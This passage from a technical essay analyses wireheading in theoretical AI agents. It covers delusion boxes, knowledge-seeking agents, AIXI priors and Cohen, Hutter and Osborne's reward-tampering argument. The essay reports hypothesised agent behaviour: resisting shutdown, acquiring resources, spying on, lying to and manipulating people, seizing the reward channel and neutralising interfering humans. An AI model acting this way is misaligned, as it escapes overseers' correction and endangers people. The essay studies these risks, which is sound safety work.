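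Preferences can also be about states of the world instead of sensor values. Torresan and colleagues tested agents with such preferences in a three-by-three grid, but those agents observed their position directly, so the two kinds of preference were equivalent. They would differ if an agent could alter its sensor values with a delusion box.

The reply works better for animals, because an animal that faked the feeling of a full belly would starve before it had many descendants. But evolution can remove such animals only if they have the means to fake the feeling. Hibbard writes that in later versions of Olds and Milner's lever experiment, rats chose the current over food to the point of starvation. The rats presumably had the usual innate expectations about food, but these did not protect them from a lever that their ancestors had never encountered. Ring and Orseau's agent has no evolutionary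 history, and in this part of their argument it cannot die.

Another defence appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises its prediction errors over the long term will explore, and so will leave the dark room. This makes sense for an animal that has to keep coping with the world, since what it learns today prevents errors later. But Ring and Orseau's predictor already plans ahead, and the box removes the later errors that exploration would have prevented. The agent would have to value information for its own sake. Some versions of active inference include a term for this, which Biehl and colleagues show is identical to the information gain that knowledge-seeking agents maximise. An agent with that term has a reason to look outside the box, but it is no longer purely a predictor.

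### The common cause

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also connects the dark room with reward, arguing that an AI agent that maximises an internal reward has its own dark room in any state where that reward stays high. The goal-seeking agent's three pictures could be called a dark room too. Ring and Orseau write that their self-deluding agents are interested "only in some inner value" and not in the environment. The agent computes that value from its inputs, and the box lets it write those inputs, so removing the reward does not solve the problem.

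An agent that can write its own inputs will delude itself only if it can write inputs that score better than the ones the world would have sent. This is easy when its utility comes from a high reward, a passed test or a correct prediction. A knowledge-seeking agent also computes its utility from its history, so if it stays out of the delusion box, the reason must be that it can't learn anything worth knowing from inputs it writes itself.

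## Does a knowledge-seeking agent stay out of the box?

Ring and Orseau argued that a knowledge-seeking agent would stay out of the box because it can already predict the output of any program it sends there. The argument holds in a deterministic world but fails if the box can produce random inputs. A revised agent from 2013 doesn't have this weakness, though it is doubtful whether either version would be safe or useful.

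### How the agent measures what it knows

The knowledge-seeking agent of 2011 measures its ignorance by $\rho(h)$, the total prior weight of the programs that are still consistent with its history. A percept that contradicts a program removes that program's weight, so $\rho(h)$ can only stay the same or fall. The agent's utility is

$$u(h) = -\rho(h)$$

and it therefore rises as the agent rules programs out. (This utility lies between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1, but adding 1 to every value would not change any choice.)

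Programs A and B, from the example of the universal prior, had weights of 4/32 and 1/32. If the agent goes left, both programs predict a reward of 0.3, so it rules out neither and $\rho(h)$ stays at 5/32, or about 0.156. If it goes right, there is a 4/5 chance that only A's weight will remain and a 1/5 chance that only B's will. The expected remaining weight is

$$\tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{4}{32} + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{32} = \tfrac{17}{160} \approx 0.106$$

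The knowledge-seeking agent goes right even if it counts only the next step. The reward-seeking agent with the same horizon went left.

Ring and Orseau give the agent an unusual horizon, in which $w(t,k)$ is 1 when $k - t = m$ and 0 otherwise. The agent cares only about how much it will know $m$ steps from now, not the order in which it learns things. But that date moves forward with every step. If an agent could learn everything about its world in 5 steps and looks 100 steps ahead, it loses nothing by waiting for one step. The same is true at the next step, so the equations allow it to wait forever. This is less of a problem under the universal prior, because there are always more programs to rule out, and wasting a step usually means ruling out fewer of them.

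### The argument for Statement 4

Statement 4 is about an agent that already knows the true environment. This informed agent uses the true program to predict the result of each action, but its utility still depends on the prior. It behaves like a teacher who knows the answer and picks experiments that will rule out as many wrong answers as possible for a class. Ring and Orseau claim that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box".

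Let $Q_B$ be the set of programs that contain a box, and let $q_b$ be the true program, which is one of them. Suppose the agent sets the box to output endless zeros. Every program in $Q_B$ then predicts zeros, whatever its inner environment is like. The zeros can therefore rule out only programs without a box, so $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below $\rho(Q_B)$.

If the agent watches the inner environment instead, it can also rule out programs that have a box but the wrong inner environment. This lowers $\rho(h)$ towards $\rho(q_b)$, which is smaller than $\rho(Q_B)$ because $Q_B$ also contains other programs. The agent therefore gets more utility by watching the inner environment.

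In the example used for the prediction-seeking agent, the programs with a box had a total weight of 1/1024, or $2^{-10}$, and the true program was 1,000 bits long. The knowledge-seeking agent can raise its utility to −1/1024 by sending itself zeros, or towards $-2^{-1000}$, which is practically 0, by studying the world. The difference is less than a thousandth, but the agent values nothing else, so it will study the world.

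The same inequality, $\rho(q_b) < \rho(Q_B)$, led the prediction-seeking agent to use the box. Each error it avoided by doing so would have ruled out programs, so the knowledge-seeking agent looks for the observations that the prediction-seeking agent avoids.

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, Orseau explained more simply that an agent can't introduce new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would introduce. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking.

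Orseau warned MIRI's readers against defining knowledge as the ability to predict every possible future. An agent with that goal might jump into a trap where its observations would be the same whatever it did, because it could then predict everything perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to such a jump, because it could no longer rule out programs once inside the trap.

### What does "consistently" leave open?

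Statement 4 allows the agent to use the box some of the time, and there are at least three situations in which it might.

A learning agent that isn't sure whether there is a delusion box can find out by trying to send it a program. If the agent asks for zeros and gets them, it can rule out many possible environments that have no box. The knowledge-seeking agent will therefore probably try the box early on, as an experiment.

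The agent also loses no information if it runs a reversible program. For example, if a program swaps black and white in every camera image, an agent that knows about the swap learns as much as it would from the original images. Statement 4 therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid only those programs that destroy information.

Because the agent values only what it will know $m$ steps from now, it can send itself zeros for a while if it has steps to spare. This does no lasting harm to its knowledge, but a supervisor might not like it.

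Ring and Orseau claim more in their conclusion than in their statement. They conclude that the agent "will not deceive itself by using the delusion box", and they apply this to the learning agent too, which they only expect to behave like the informed one. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau partly closed this gap by proving that the learning agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. This means that the difference between the utility it can expect and the utility an informed agent could expect from the same position shrinks to zero over time. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it may stop exploring too early.

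### An agent that watches static

The argument for Statement 4 assumes that the agent's own program determines what comes out of the box. If the box can toss coins, the agent could program it to produce random percepts, which the agent would not be able to predict.

Suppose the agent is in one of two equally likely worlds and can find out which by looking at a switch, so it has exactly one bit to learn. It can also watch tosses of a fair coin, which behaves the same way in both worlds. In random worlds, $\rho(h)$ is the probability that the agent's prior gave to the percepts it has received. The first look at the switch halves $\rho(h)$, because the agent expected each position with probability 1/2. Looking at the switch again doesn't change $\rho(h)$, but every coin toss the agent watches halves it.

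Each halving counts as one bit of surprise. Information gain is how much the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in has fallen. The table shows both over ten steps and adds a device that tosses two coins at once.

| What the agent does | Surprise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the switch ten times | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Watches one coin ten times | 10 bits | 0 |
| Looks at the switch once, then watches one coin | 10 bits | 1 bit |
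| Watches two coins ten times | 20 bits | 0 |
| Looks at the switch once, then watches two coins | 19 bits | 1 bit |

With one coin, the 2011 agent has no reason to look at the switch rather than watch the coin for all ten steps. With two coins, it prefers never to look at the switch, so it would never find out which world it is in. Watching only the coins brings $\rho(h)$ down to about one in a million, and a single look at the switch would leave it twice as high.

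This can happen even in Ring and Orseau's model, where every environment is a deterministic program. A program can contain a long list of coin tosses, and the universal prior includes one such program for every possible list. Each toss rules out half of the remaining programs, so the agent learns more about which one it is in. But it learns only a record of past tosses, which doesn't help it predict anything else.

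A box that can toss coins would be even more attractive to the agent than the device in the example. If a percept has $n$ bits, a program that picks each bit at random gives the agent $n$ bits of surprise at every step, the most any source could give. A camera image of a real room gives much less, because most of it looks like the previous image. The 2011 agent would therefore use this box all the time, and Statement 4 would be false.

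Hibbard says the argument works only if the programs in the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the environment. The second condition matters because an agent that could already predict the environment would learn nothing by observing it. Even under these conditions, Hibbard says only that the agent "may" choose observations from the environment.

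Orseau acknowledged the problem. He told MIRI that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might stare forever at the static on a detuned television. He added that this could well count as self-delusion.

Limited computing power causes a related problem. Suppose a real agent programs the box to output the digits of a number that would take the agent years to calculate. The program determines every digit, but the agent can't predict them, so they surprise it. Orseau's point that the agent already knows what it would introduce holds only if the agent can predict what its own programs will do.

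### Rewarding information gain

The fix is to reward the agent for information gain instead of surprise. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines such an agent, called KL-KSA. KSA stands for knowledge-seeking agent, and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

Each possible environment $\nu$ may now be random and gives a probability $\nu(e)$ to each percept $e$. The agent holds a degree of belief $w(\nu)$ in each environment and predicts percepts by averaging over them:

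$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e)$$

After a percept, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies $w(\nu)$ by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. Its uncertainty is the entropy of its beliefs, written $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, which is 0 when it is certain and 1 bit when it is divided equally between two environments. Its utility at each step is the fall in that uncertainty:

$$u = \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{after}})$$

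Aslanides derives what the agent can expect to gain from its next percept:

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi) = \sum_e \nu(e)\,\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The divergence is large when $\nu$ gives its own percepts a much higher probability than the agent's average prediction does. In the example, both worlds and the agent give heads a probability of 1/2, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the expected gain from the coin is 0. Each world gives one position of the switch a probability of 1, while the agent gives each position a probability of 1/2, so the ratio is 2 and the expected gain is 1 bit.

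The expected surprise that attracted the older agent is the sum of this gain and the randomness of the environments themselves:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(\xi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi) + \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{Ent}(\nu)$$

If every environment is deterministic, the last term is 0 and the agent can learn from anything that surprises it, which is why the 2011 agent works in such environments. When environments are random, the last term can be large even if there is nothing left to learn.

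A percept sometimes makes the agent less certain. If the agent is 90% sure of one of two worlds, its uncertainty is 0.47 bits. A percept that lowers its confidence to 50% raises its uncertainty to 1 bit, so its utility for that step is −0.53. The agent still has no reason to avoid a test, because the expected gain from a test is never negative.

The total information gain over all steps is also limited, because it equals the agent's initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. An agent that is unsure between two worlds can therefore never gain more than one bit in total. A coin can provide surprise forever and a delusion box can provide reward forever, but the total information gain from either is limited.

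### What the repaired agent learns

Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. They also show that it learns the true environment, meaning that it can eventually predict what would happen even if it acted differently. AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the value of its own policy. The results for KL-KSA hold for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior, including a universal prior over all computable stochastic environments.

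Like AIXI, the agent may still never become certain of a single hypothesis. Aslanides's example is the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday.

The repair also removes the reason for using a box that can toss coins. An agent that knows the box's program learns nothing from a fixed output, because it can predict that output exactly. It also learns nothing from random output, because it already knows the probabilities and the individual outcomes don't depend on which world it is in. It can learn about the inner environment only by letting some of that environment's output through.

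If the agent didn't know whether the coin was fair, it would watch some tosses to find out and then stop watching. Orseau told MIRI that the new agent would similarly probably not concentrate on one source for too long, and might explore elsewhere before returning to it.

Both agents can still use the box when they have nothing left to learn. Every action is then worth the same to them, so whether they use it depends on how they break ties.

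### The agents in a maze

Aslanides compared three knowledge-seeking agents, KL-KSA, Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA, in the 10-by-10 maze described earlier. The last two seek surprise. Square-KSA's utility, which resembles the 2011 definition, is the negative of the probability it gave to its latest percept. Shannon-KSA's is the negative logarithm of that probability. In deterministic worlds, all three agents behave as knowledge-seekers.

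In one test, Aslanides put a noise tile next to the starting point. The tile sent random percepts from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything the agents expected to find elsewhere. The two surprise-seeking agents watched the tile incessantly and did not explore, while KL-KSA ignored it and explored the maze. The tile works much like a delusion box that runs a random program, so this test is close to the case in which Statement 4 fails.

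In another test, the only noise came from the usual dispenser's random payouts. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and measured the share of reachable tiles it visited. The agents used two sets of beliefs. In one, they had separate beliefs about each tile, and in the other, they knew everything except where the single dispenser was. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

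| Agent | Separate beliefs about each tile | Only the dispenser's location unknown |
|---|---|---|
| KL-KSA | 98.8% (0.9) | 77.2% (20.6) |
| Square-KSA | 86.9% (7.8) | 66.2% (27.4) |
| Shannon-KSA | 72.7% (10.0) | 65.9% (29.6) |

KL-KSA visited the most tiles in both cases, but the right-hand column is weak evidence that it is the better learner. Once an agent found the dispenser, it knew everything about the maze. Every action then had zero value to KL-KSA, so it wandered at random and visited more tiles. The surprise-seeking agents stayed on the dispenser, because its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict. This wandering accounts for part of the 11-point gap between KL-KSA and Square-KSA, which is a little over twice its standard error.

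The left-hand column is better evidence because its agents still had something to learn after finding the dispenser. KL-KSA visited over 90% of the tiles within 100 steps. But Shannon-KSA's low score may be partly due to the planning software. Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so an extremely improbable event can have very high utility, and Aslanides suggests that the planner pursued such events.

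Aslanides also could not explain one result. When only the dispenser's location was unknown, both surprise-seeking agents collected more reward than the reward-seeking agent did. Their high reward makes sense, because the only source of noise was also the only source of reward. But with the same beliefs and planner, the reward-seeking agent should have done at least as well. Aslanides considered a bug in the planner but thought it unlikely. Until somebody explains this result, the large differences in these experiments are safer to rely on than the small ones.

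KL-KSA also takes a lot of computation. It has to calculate the entropy of its beliefs at every step of every future it simulates, so its planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. The mazes needed at most about a hundred hypotheses.

### Would it be a good design for a general AI?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of their four agents that behaves as designed. The case that the repaired agent behaves as designed is even stronger, but an agent can do exactly what it was designed to do and still be useless to its designers.

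A knowledge-seeking cleaning robot would study the floor until it could predict how dirt behaves, then move on. It would clean only when cleaning was a good experiment, and it might also spill things as an experiment. Orseau presents the agent's independence as an advantage, since it needs no teacher and doesn't depend on arbitrary rewards, but this independence also leaves its designers no way to give it a task.

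A knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from acquiring knowledge and none from sharing it, so people might not benefit from what it discovers. It would answer a question truthfully only if it expected to learn at least as much from people's reaction to the truth as from their reaction to a lie.

Hibbard suggests the knowledge-seeking utility function $-\rho(h)$ as one option for a training period, in which the agent learns about its environment before switching to the utility function its designers want it to maximise. This may be the most practical use of knowledge-seeking, but it doesn't solve the problem of the delusion box. If the later utility function depends only on the agent's inputs, then after the switch the agent will understand the box very well and have a reason to use it.

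### What would it do to the things it studies?

Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking agents could still take unintended instrumental actions, by which he means harmful things an agent does because they help increase its utility. His examples for AI agents in general include spying on people, lying to them and manipulating them. A knowledge-seeking agent would gain utility directly from spying.

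Ring and Orseau write that the agent is interested in every part of its environment, especially the more complex parts. People are complex, so the agent would probably want to study them. This gives it some reason to keep them alive, because it can't observe the behaviour of a dead person. But it would value a person only as long as it expected to learn more from them than from using the same time and materials another way. It would also have no objection to an experiment that hurt or killed its subject if the result was informative enough.

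The agent might also try to gain control over its surroundings. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that universal agents can seek power out of curiosity as well as for future reward. They use a quantity called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next and is high where the agent can bring about many distinguishable outcomes. If two regions offer the same immediate reward, an agent that values empowerment will enter the one that gives it more possible actions and more to find out. Hayashi and Takahashi say that their concern about power-seeking applies even to an AI scientist that pursues the truth purely out of curiosity.

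Their mathematics does not quite establish this. It concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every plan. They show that as Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches the optimal behaviour, an approximate measure of its empowerment becomes exact. This does not show that the agent chooses actions that make its empowerment large. Self-AIXI also maximises reward, so the result is not about a pure knowledge-seeker. Empowerment also differs from information gain, because an agent that fully understands and controls its world has a lot of empowerment but nothing left to learn. The work includes no experiments and assumes unlimited computing power and an agent that can estimate its own empowerment.

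A simpler argument leads to much the same worry. An agent can carry out more experiments if it has more equipment, energy and freedom of movement, and none if it is switched off. A knowledge-seeking agent therefore has a reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off, as long as it expects to learn more. This argument does not depend on the mathematics above or on any special theory of curiosity.

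### Dangerous experiments

An agent that tries everything may destroy itself. In the theory of these agents, a trap is a situation that the agent can enter but never leave. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always return to where it was, but this assumption can fail in real environments. Orseau pointed out to MIRI that even an agent whose program runs safely outside its world can predict that a falling anvil would destroy its sensors and end its supply of information.

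KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps because it couldn't learn anything more inside one. Suppose it can gain 1,000 bits in safe places and another 10 bits behind a door that has a 10% chance of leading to a trap. Opening the door first would lose it an expected 100 bits from the safe places, while opening it last would lose none of them. An agent with enough time will therefore explore the safe places first and then open the door.

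This is more cautious than random exploration, but the agent's caution doesn't come from valuing its own existence. Ring and Orseau argue separately that the knowledge-seeking agent is not equivalent to one that only tries to survive. Its caution also doesn't protect anyone else. The agent counts only the information it would itself lose, so it would treat an experiment that endangered a city as safe if its own sensors were far enough away and it had little left to learn from the city.

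Caution also conflicts with asymptotic optimality, the usual standard for a good learner. Aslanides notes that in an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can meet this standard only if it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into a trap. From then on it meets the standard easily, because no other behaviour could do better from there. An agent that is proven to become optimal in the long run may therefore still have ruined its prospects along the way.

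## Would a learning agent ever find out that it can seize its reward?

Ring and Orseau assume that a learning agent would discover the delusion box by exploring, but it could do so only if it could represent the box and had some way to learn that the box works. AIXI can represent the box, but whether it would ever try the box depends on its prior and horizon, and under some universal priors it never would.

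### Can AIXI represent the box?

AIXI acts as though it were outside the world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate. The paper mentions the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons. Events in the game affect what the player does next, but they can't rewrite the player's mind. Similarly, AIXI responds to its percepts, but the rule by which it picks actions stays the same in every environment it considers.

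The delusion box is on the environment's side of this split, so AIXI can form beliefs about it as it does about anything else there. In a physical machine built on AIXI's principles, the split would fall where the algorithm reads its input. The environment would include even the memory cell that holds the reward just before the algorithm reads it, while the stored history and the code that picks actions would belong to the agent.

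In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) objects to this split through an imaginary dialogue. A falling anvil could destroy a robot running an approximation of AIXI, but the agent has no hypothesis in which damage to the robot changes its own reasoning. AIXI's defender in the dialogue suggests pointing a scanner at the robot's transistors. Bensinger replies that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's output, but would still assume that it will choose its future actions by the usual rule, with its memories intact. More data can't correct this assumption, because it is built into AIXI's equations.

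Bensinger does not think this blindness would stop AIXI from seizing its reward. In the same dialogue, he argues that AIXI would learn about the people who press the reward button, realise that its best policy is to take control of the button, and neutralise anyone who might interfere.

Readers disagreed about how much AIXI can learn about damage to itself. One pointed out that some of the programs AIXI considers ignore all its actions after a certain event, so it could at least learn that an anvil would end its influence. In another comment under Bensinger's post, Wyeth reported Hutter's view that the problem won't matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of itself by watching its actions through its camera, much as people see their own hands when they write. The dispute affects whether the agent would protect itself, but not whether AIXI can represent the box.

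### An agent that models its own actions

The simplest way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions along with its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter found no proof that it would, so they analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI considers programs that take its actions as input, whereas joint AIXI considers programs that generate the whole history, including the actions. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the history and predicts the next percept.

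This makes the agent's own action evidence about the world. Suppose joint AIXI gives equal weight to two programs, one that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent going left and one that assigns 0.1. If the agent goes left, its belief in the first program rises from 50% to 90% before any percept arrives. Ordinary AIXI's belief would stay at 50%, because it learns about its environment only from percepts.

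Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI's method of prediction can fail even in a trivial world where each percept is a copy of the latest action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero, whereas ordinary AIXI's never falls below a fixed positive level. The universal distribution leaves some probability unassigned, to allow for programs that stop producing output. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they always add up to 1 partly fixes the problem. The agent then eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, but nobody knows whether this extends to random environments.

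The failure is a worst case in which an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose them itself, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice. They think another design, reflective AIXI, resolves these problems neatly. Its hypotheses also include machines with access to a special oracle, which makes the agent no harder to compute than the worlds it considers.

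If the inner environment is deterministic, the positive result applies to a world with a delusion box, so the rescaled agent would learn to predict what it receives when it uses the box. But the result only covers percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent that has never reprogrammed the box can predict what would happen if it did.

### Why AIXI might never try the box

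Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI can fail to become optimal in the long run. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, attribute such failures to too little exploration, since AIXI may never correct a mistaken initial belief that an action is bad.

An agent can fail to discover that a delusion box would raise its reward. An agent that earns 0.5 per step and looks 100 steps ahead will risk a little reward to test the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 1/101. If it puts the chance at 1/200, it keeps working instead. The box, if there is one, is still running the identity function, so the agent receives the same percepts with or without it, and its belief stays at 1/200. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same horizon, so it makes the same decision forever, even if the box is there and would double its reward.

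The agent would try the box if its horizon grew beyond 199 steps, or if something else, such as seeing an engineer repair one of its sensors, strengthened its belief that it could seize its reward. Earning more reward without the box would never persuade it to try.

Leike and Hutter show that the prior can have a much stronger effect than this. There are many universal priors, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for pure prediction, since it changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but they found that this guarantee does not extend to AIXI.

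Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". Take any policy $\pi$ that a computer could follow, such as "clean the floor and never reprogram the box", and any universal mixture $\xi$, which is the average prediction of all computable environments under some universal prior. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. For any small number $\varepsilon$, they define a new mixture:

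$$\xi' := \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The new mixture is universal too, because it still gives every computable environment some weight. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ give the agent's percepts the same probability while it follows $\pi$, so its belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and its belief in $\xi$ stays at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.

Suppose the agent considers departing from $\pi$. (Value here means a weighted average of future rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1.) Departing is worth nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its expected value is at most

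$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon$$

The agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent is about 91% sure that any departure from $\pi$ leads to hell, so even a perfect delusion box is worth at most 0.09 to it. A cleaning robot that expects 0.5 from cleaning will never try the box. This is consistent with Statement 1, because the robot gives the box at most a 9% chance of working, far below the general threshold of 67%.

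The same construction can make AIXI wirehead. If $\pi$ is "set the box to output a reward of 1", a dogmatic prior with a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes AIXI send that program at its first step, before it has any evidence that the box exists. A universal prior by itself therefore doesn't determine whether AIXI wireheads.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. The prior scrambles the agent's actions with $m$ random bits, so that on average no action affects the percepts in those steps. Every action then has the same value, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter admit that this prior is unnatural, since it comes from a programming language in which every program is longer than $m$ bits.

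The dogmatic prior is contrived too. In an ordinary programming language, "departing from $\pi$ leads to a reward of 0 forever" should take about as many bits as "departing from $\pi$ leads to a reward of 1 forever", so the two hypotheses would have similar prior weight and their effects on the agent's choice would roughly cancel. I doubt an engineer would choose a dogmatic prior by accident.

 

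But nobody has found a principled way to pick out one language as the natural one. "AIXI will wirehead" is therefore a claim about AIXI with a reasonable prior and a long horizon, in a world where the delusion box is fairly easy to describe, rather than a theorem about AIXI in general.

Poor exploration would be a bad way to keep an agent from using a delusion box, because the agent would also miss better ways of doing its job. Leike and Hutter mention several remedies, including an extra exploration component and optimism about untested options. These all make the agent try more things, so a reward-seeking agent would also be more likely to discover the box.

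### The box with a number on it

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that an advanced agent would have a good reason to find out whether it can seize its reward.

Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose we have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. (This is not a delusion box.) A camera films the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. The box is magic to rule out a badly chosen measure of success as the cause of what follows.

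The agent has to learn where its reward comes from, and several explanations fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number on the box (the distal model), the number that reaches the camera (the proximal model), or another number, such as the one that travels down the wire. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the numbers in the distal and proximal models are equal, so the agent can't use ordinary experience to tell which of the two is right.

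The agent can use a piece of paper to tell the two models apart. If it writes a 1 on the paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1 because of the way its designers connected the camera. The table shows the agent's beliefs if it starts out strongly favouring the distal model.

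| | Distal model | Proximal model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 99% | 1% |
| After a million ordinary rewards | 99% | 1% |
| After the test with the paper | 0% | 100% |

A longer hypothesis, that the reward is the number on the box except when paper is in the way, might survive. But it makes the same predictions about paper, so the agent would behave the same way.

### Is the test worth making?

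The agent can expect to gain from the test even though it is 99% sure that it will learn nothing useful. Suppose it plans 1,000 steps ahead, the box usually shows 0.4, and the agent gives up 0.4 in reward to prepare the test. If the proximal model is right, the agent can collect 1 instead of 0.4 at every step, a gain of 600. The expected gain is 1% of that, or 6, which is 15 times the reward it gives up.

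The test raises expected reward whenever the agent's belief in the proximal model is above 0.4/600, or one in 1,500. Under the universal prior, the test is therefore still worthwhile if the proximal model takes up to 10 more bits to describe than the distal one, or up to 20 more with a horizon of a million steps. Cohen makes the same point without numbers in a forum comment, saying that an agent with a long horizon will still run a test that sacrifices little reward, even if the intended explanation is quite a bit more plausible than the unintended one.

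The agent might not need to run a test. If the camera once misread the display, or somebody walked in front of the camera, an agent that could also see the box in some other way would learn what the test would have shown.

### The six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen told Hear This Idea how most of them could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A system with a fixed way of doing one narrow task |
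| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent that Cohen designed to plan differently |
| 3. It doesn't find the distal model vastly more plausible from the start | A chess program |
| 4. Testing costs it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, which cares only about reward received before the door opens |
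| 6. It can beat a less capable opponent in a contest that it is possible to win | Cohen gives no exception |

The third assumption depends heavily on the task, as the chess program shows. "I get reward when I win" is a very short model. The proximal model has to describe a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game, which takes far more than 10 or 20 extra bits. The program could also hardly test the proximal model, because its only actions are chess moves. An agent that works in the real world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little to what the agent has to describe.

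The dogmatic prior is another exception, because an agent that expects hell if it departs from its routine expects to lose a lot of reward by testing. The 2022 argument is therefore consistent with Leike and Hutter's result. It replaces Ring and Orseau's assumption about exploration with more specific assumptions about the agent's prior, planning and horizon.

### Objections to the first four assumptions

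A host of the podcast suggested showing the agent the paper during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could adopt a slightly longer proximal model, on which the reward is what the camera sees unless the "doesn't count" button is down. This makes the proximal model less plausible, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether repeated moves of this kind could rule it out. The figures above suggest that to rule it out, designers would have to add more than 10 bits to the proximal model for an agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps, and about one more bit each time the horizon doubled.

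Designers could instead build the agent with a very strong bias towards the distal model. Cohen thinks such closed-mindedness would make an agent less capable. In his example, the goal of a video game is to reach a star that has always been on the right of the screen. When the star appears on the left, a good agent tries one explanation of its past success and changes its behaviour if that explanation was wrong. An agent that was certain it had to go right would keep failing. This is a fair point about biases in general, but a bias towards the truth about what the designers want would not make the agent worse at their task.

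The fourth assumption seems weaker than Cohen suggests, because a supervisor who saw the agent cover its camera might switch it off. In the example above, the agent expects 400 from honest work and about 406 from the test, so a 1.4% chance that the test gets it switched off at once would be enough to deter it. A longer horizon barely helps, because the agent then has more reward to lose as well as to gain. Cohen responds that a brilliant agent can usually devise an experiment that sacrifices little reward, but here nobody could notice the experiment or mind it.

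The best-known objection comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. On this view, a trained system may never investigate where its reward comes from, so the argument would not apply to it.

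Cohen replied on the podcast Hear This Idea that an agent playing one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score, as information about what it should be doing. He said the agent can interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any person at getting reward without trying to get it.

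The first reply works only for agents that, like AIXI, keep learning their goal as they act. The disagreement about AIXI is smaller than the essay's title suggests, because a note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a system's behaviour directly, whereas AIXI plans with a model of the world. How far the objection holds for trained networks is a separate, empirical question.

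### From the camera to the world's energy

Once the agent accepts the proximal model, it wants to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Holding up a piece of paper works only until somebody takes the paper away. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a general-audience article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that could damage the camera. The agent can always use more energy to make such damage less likely.

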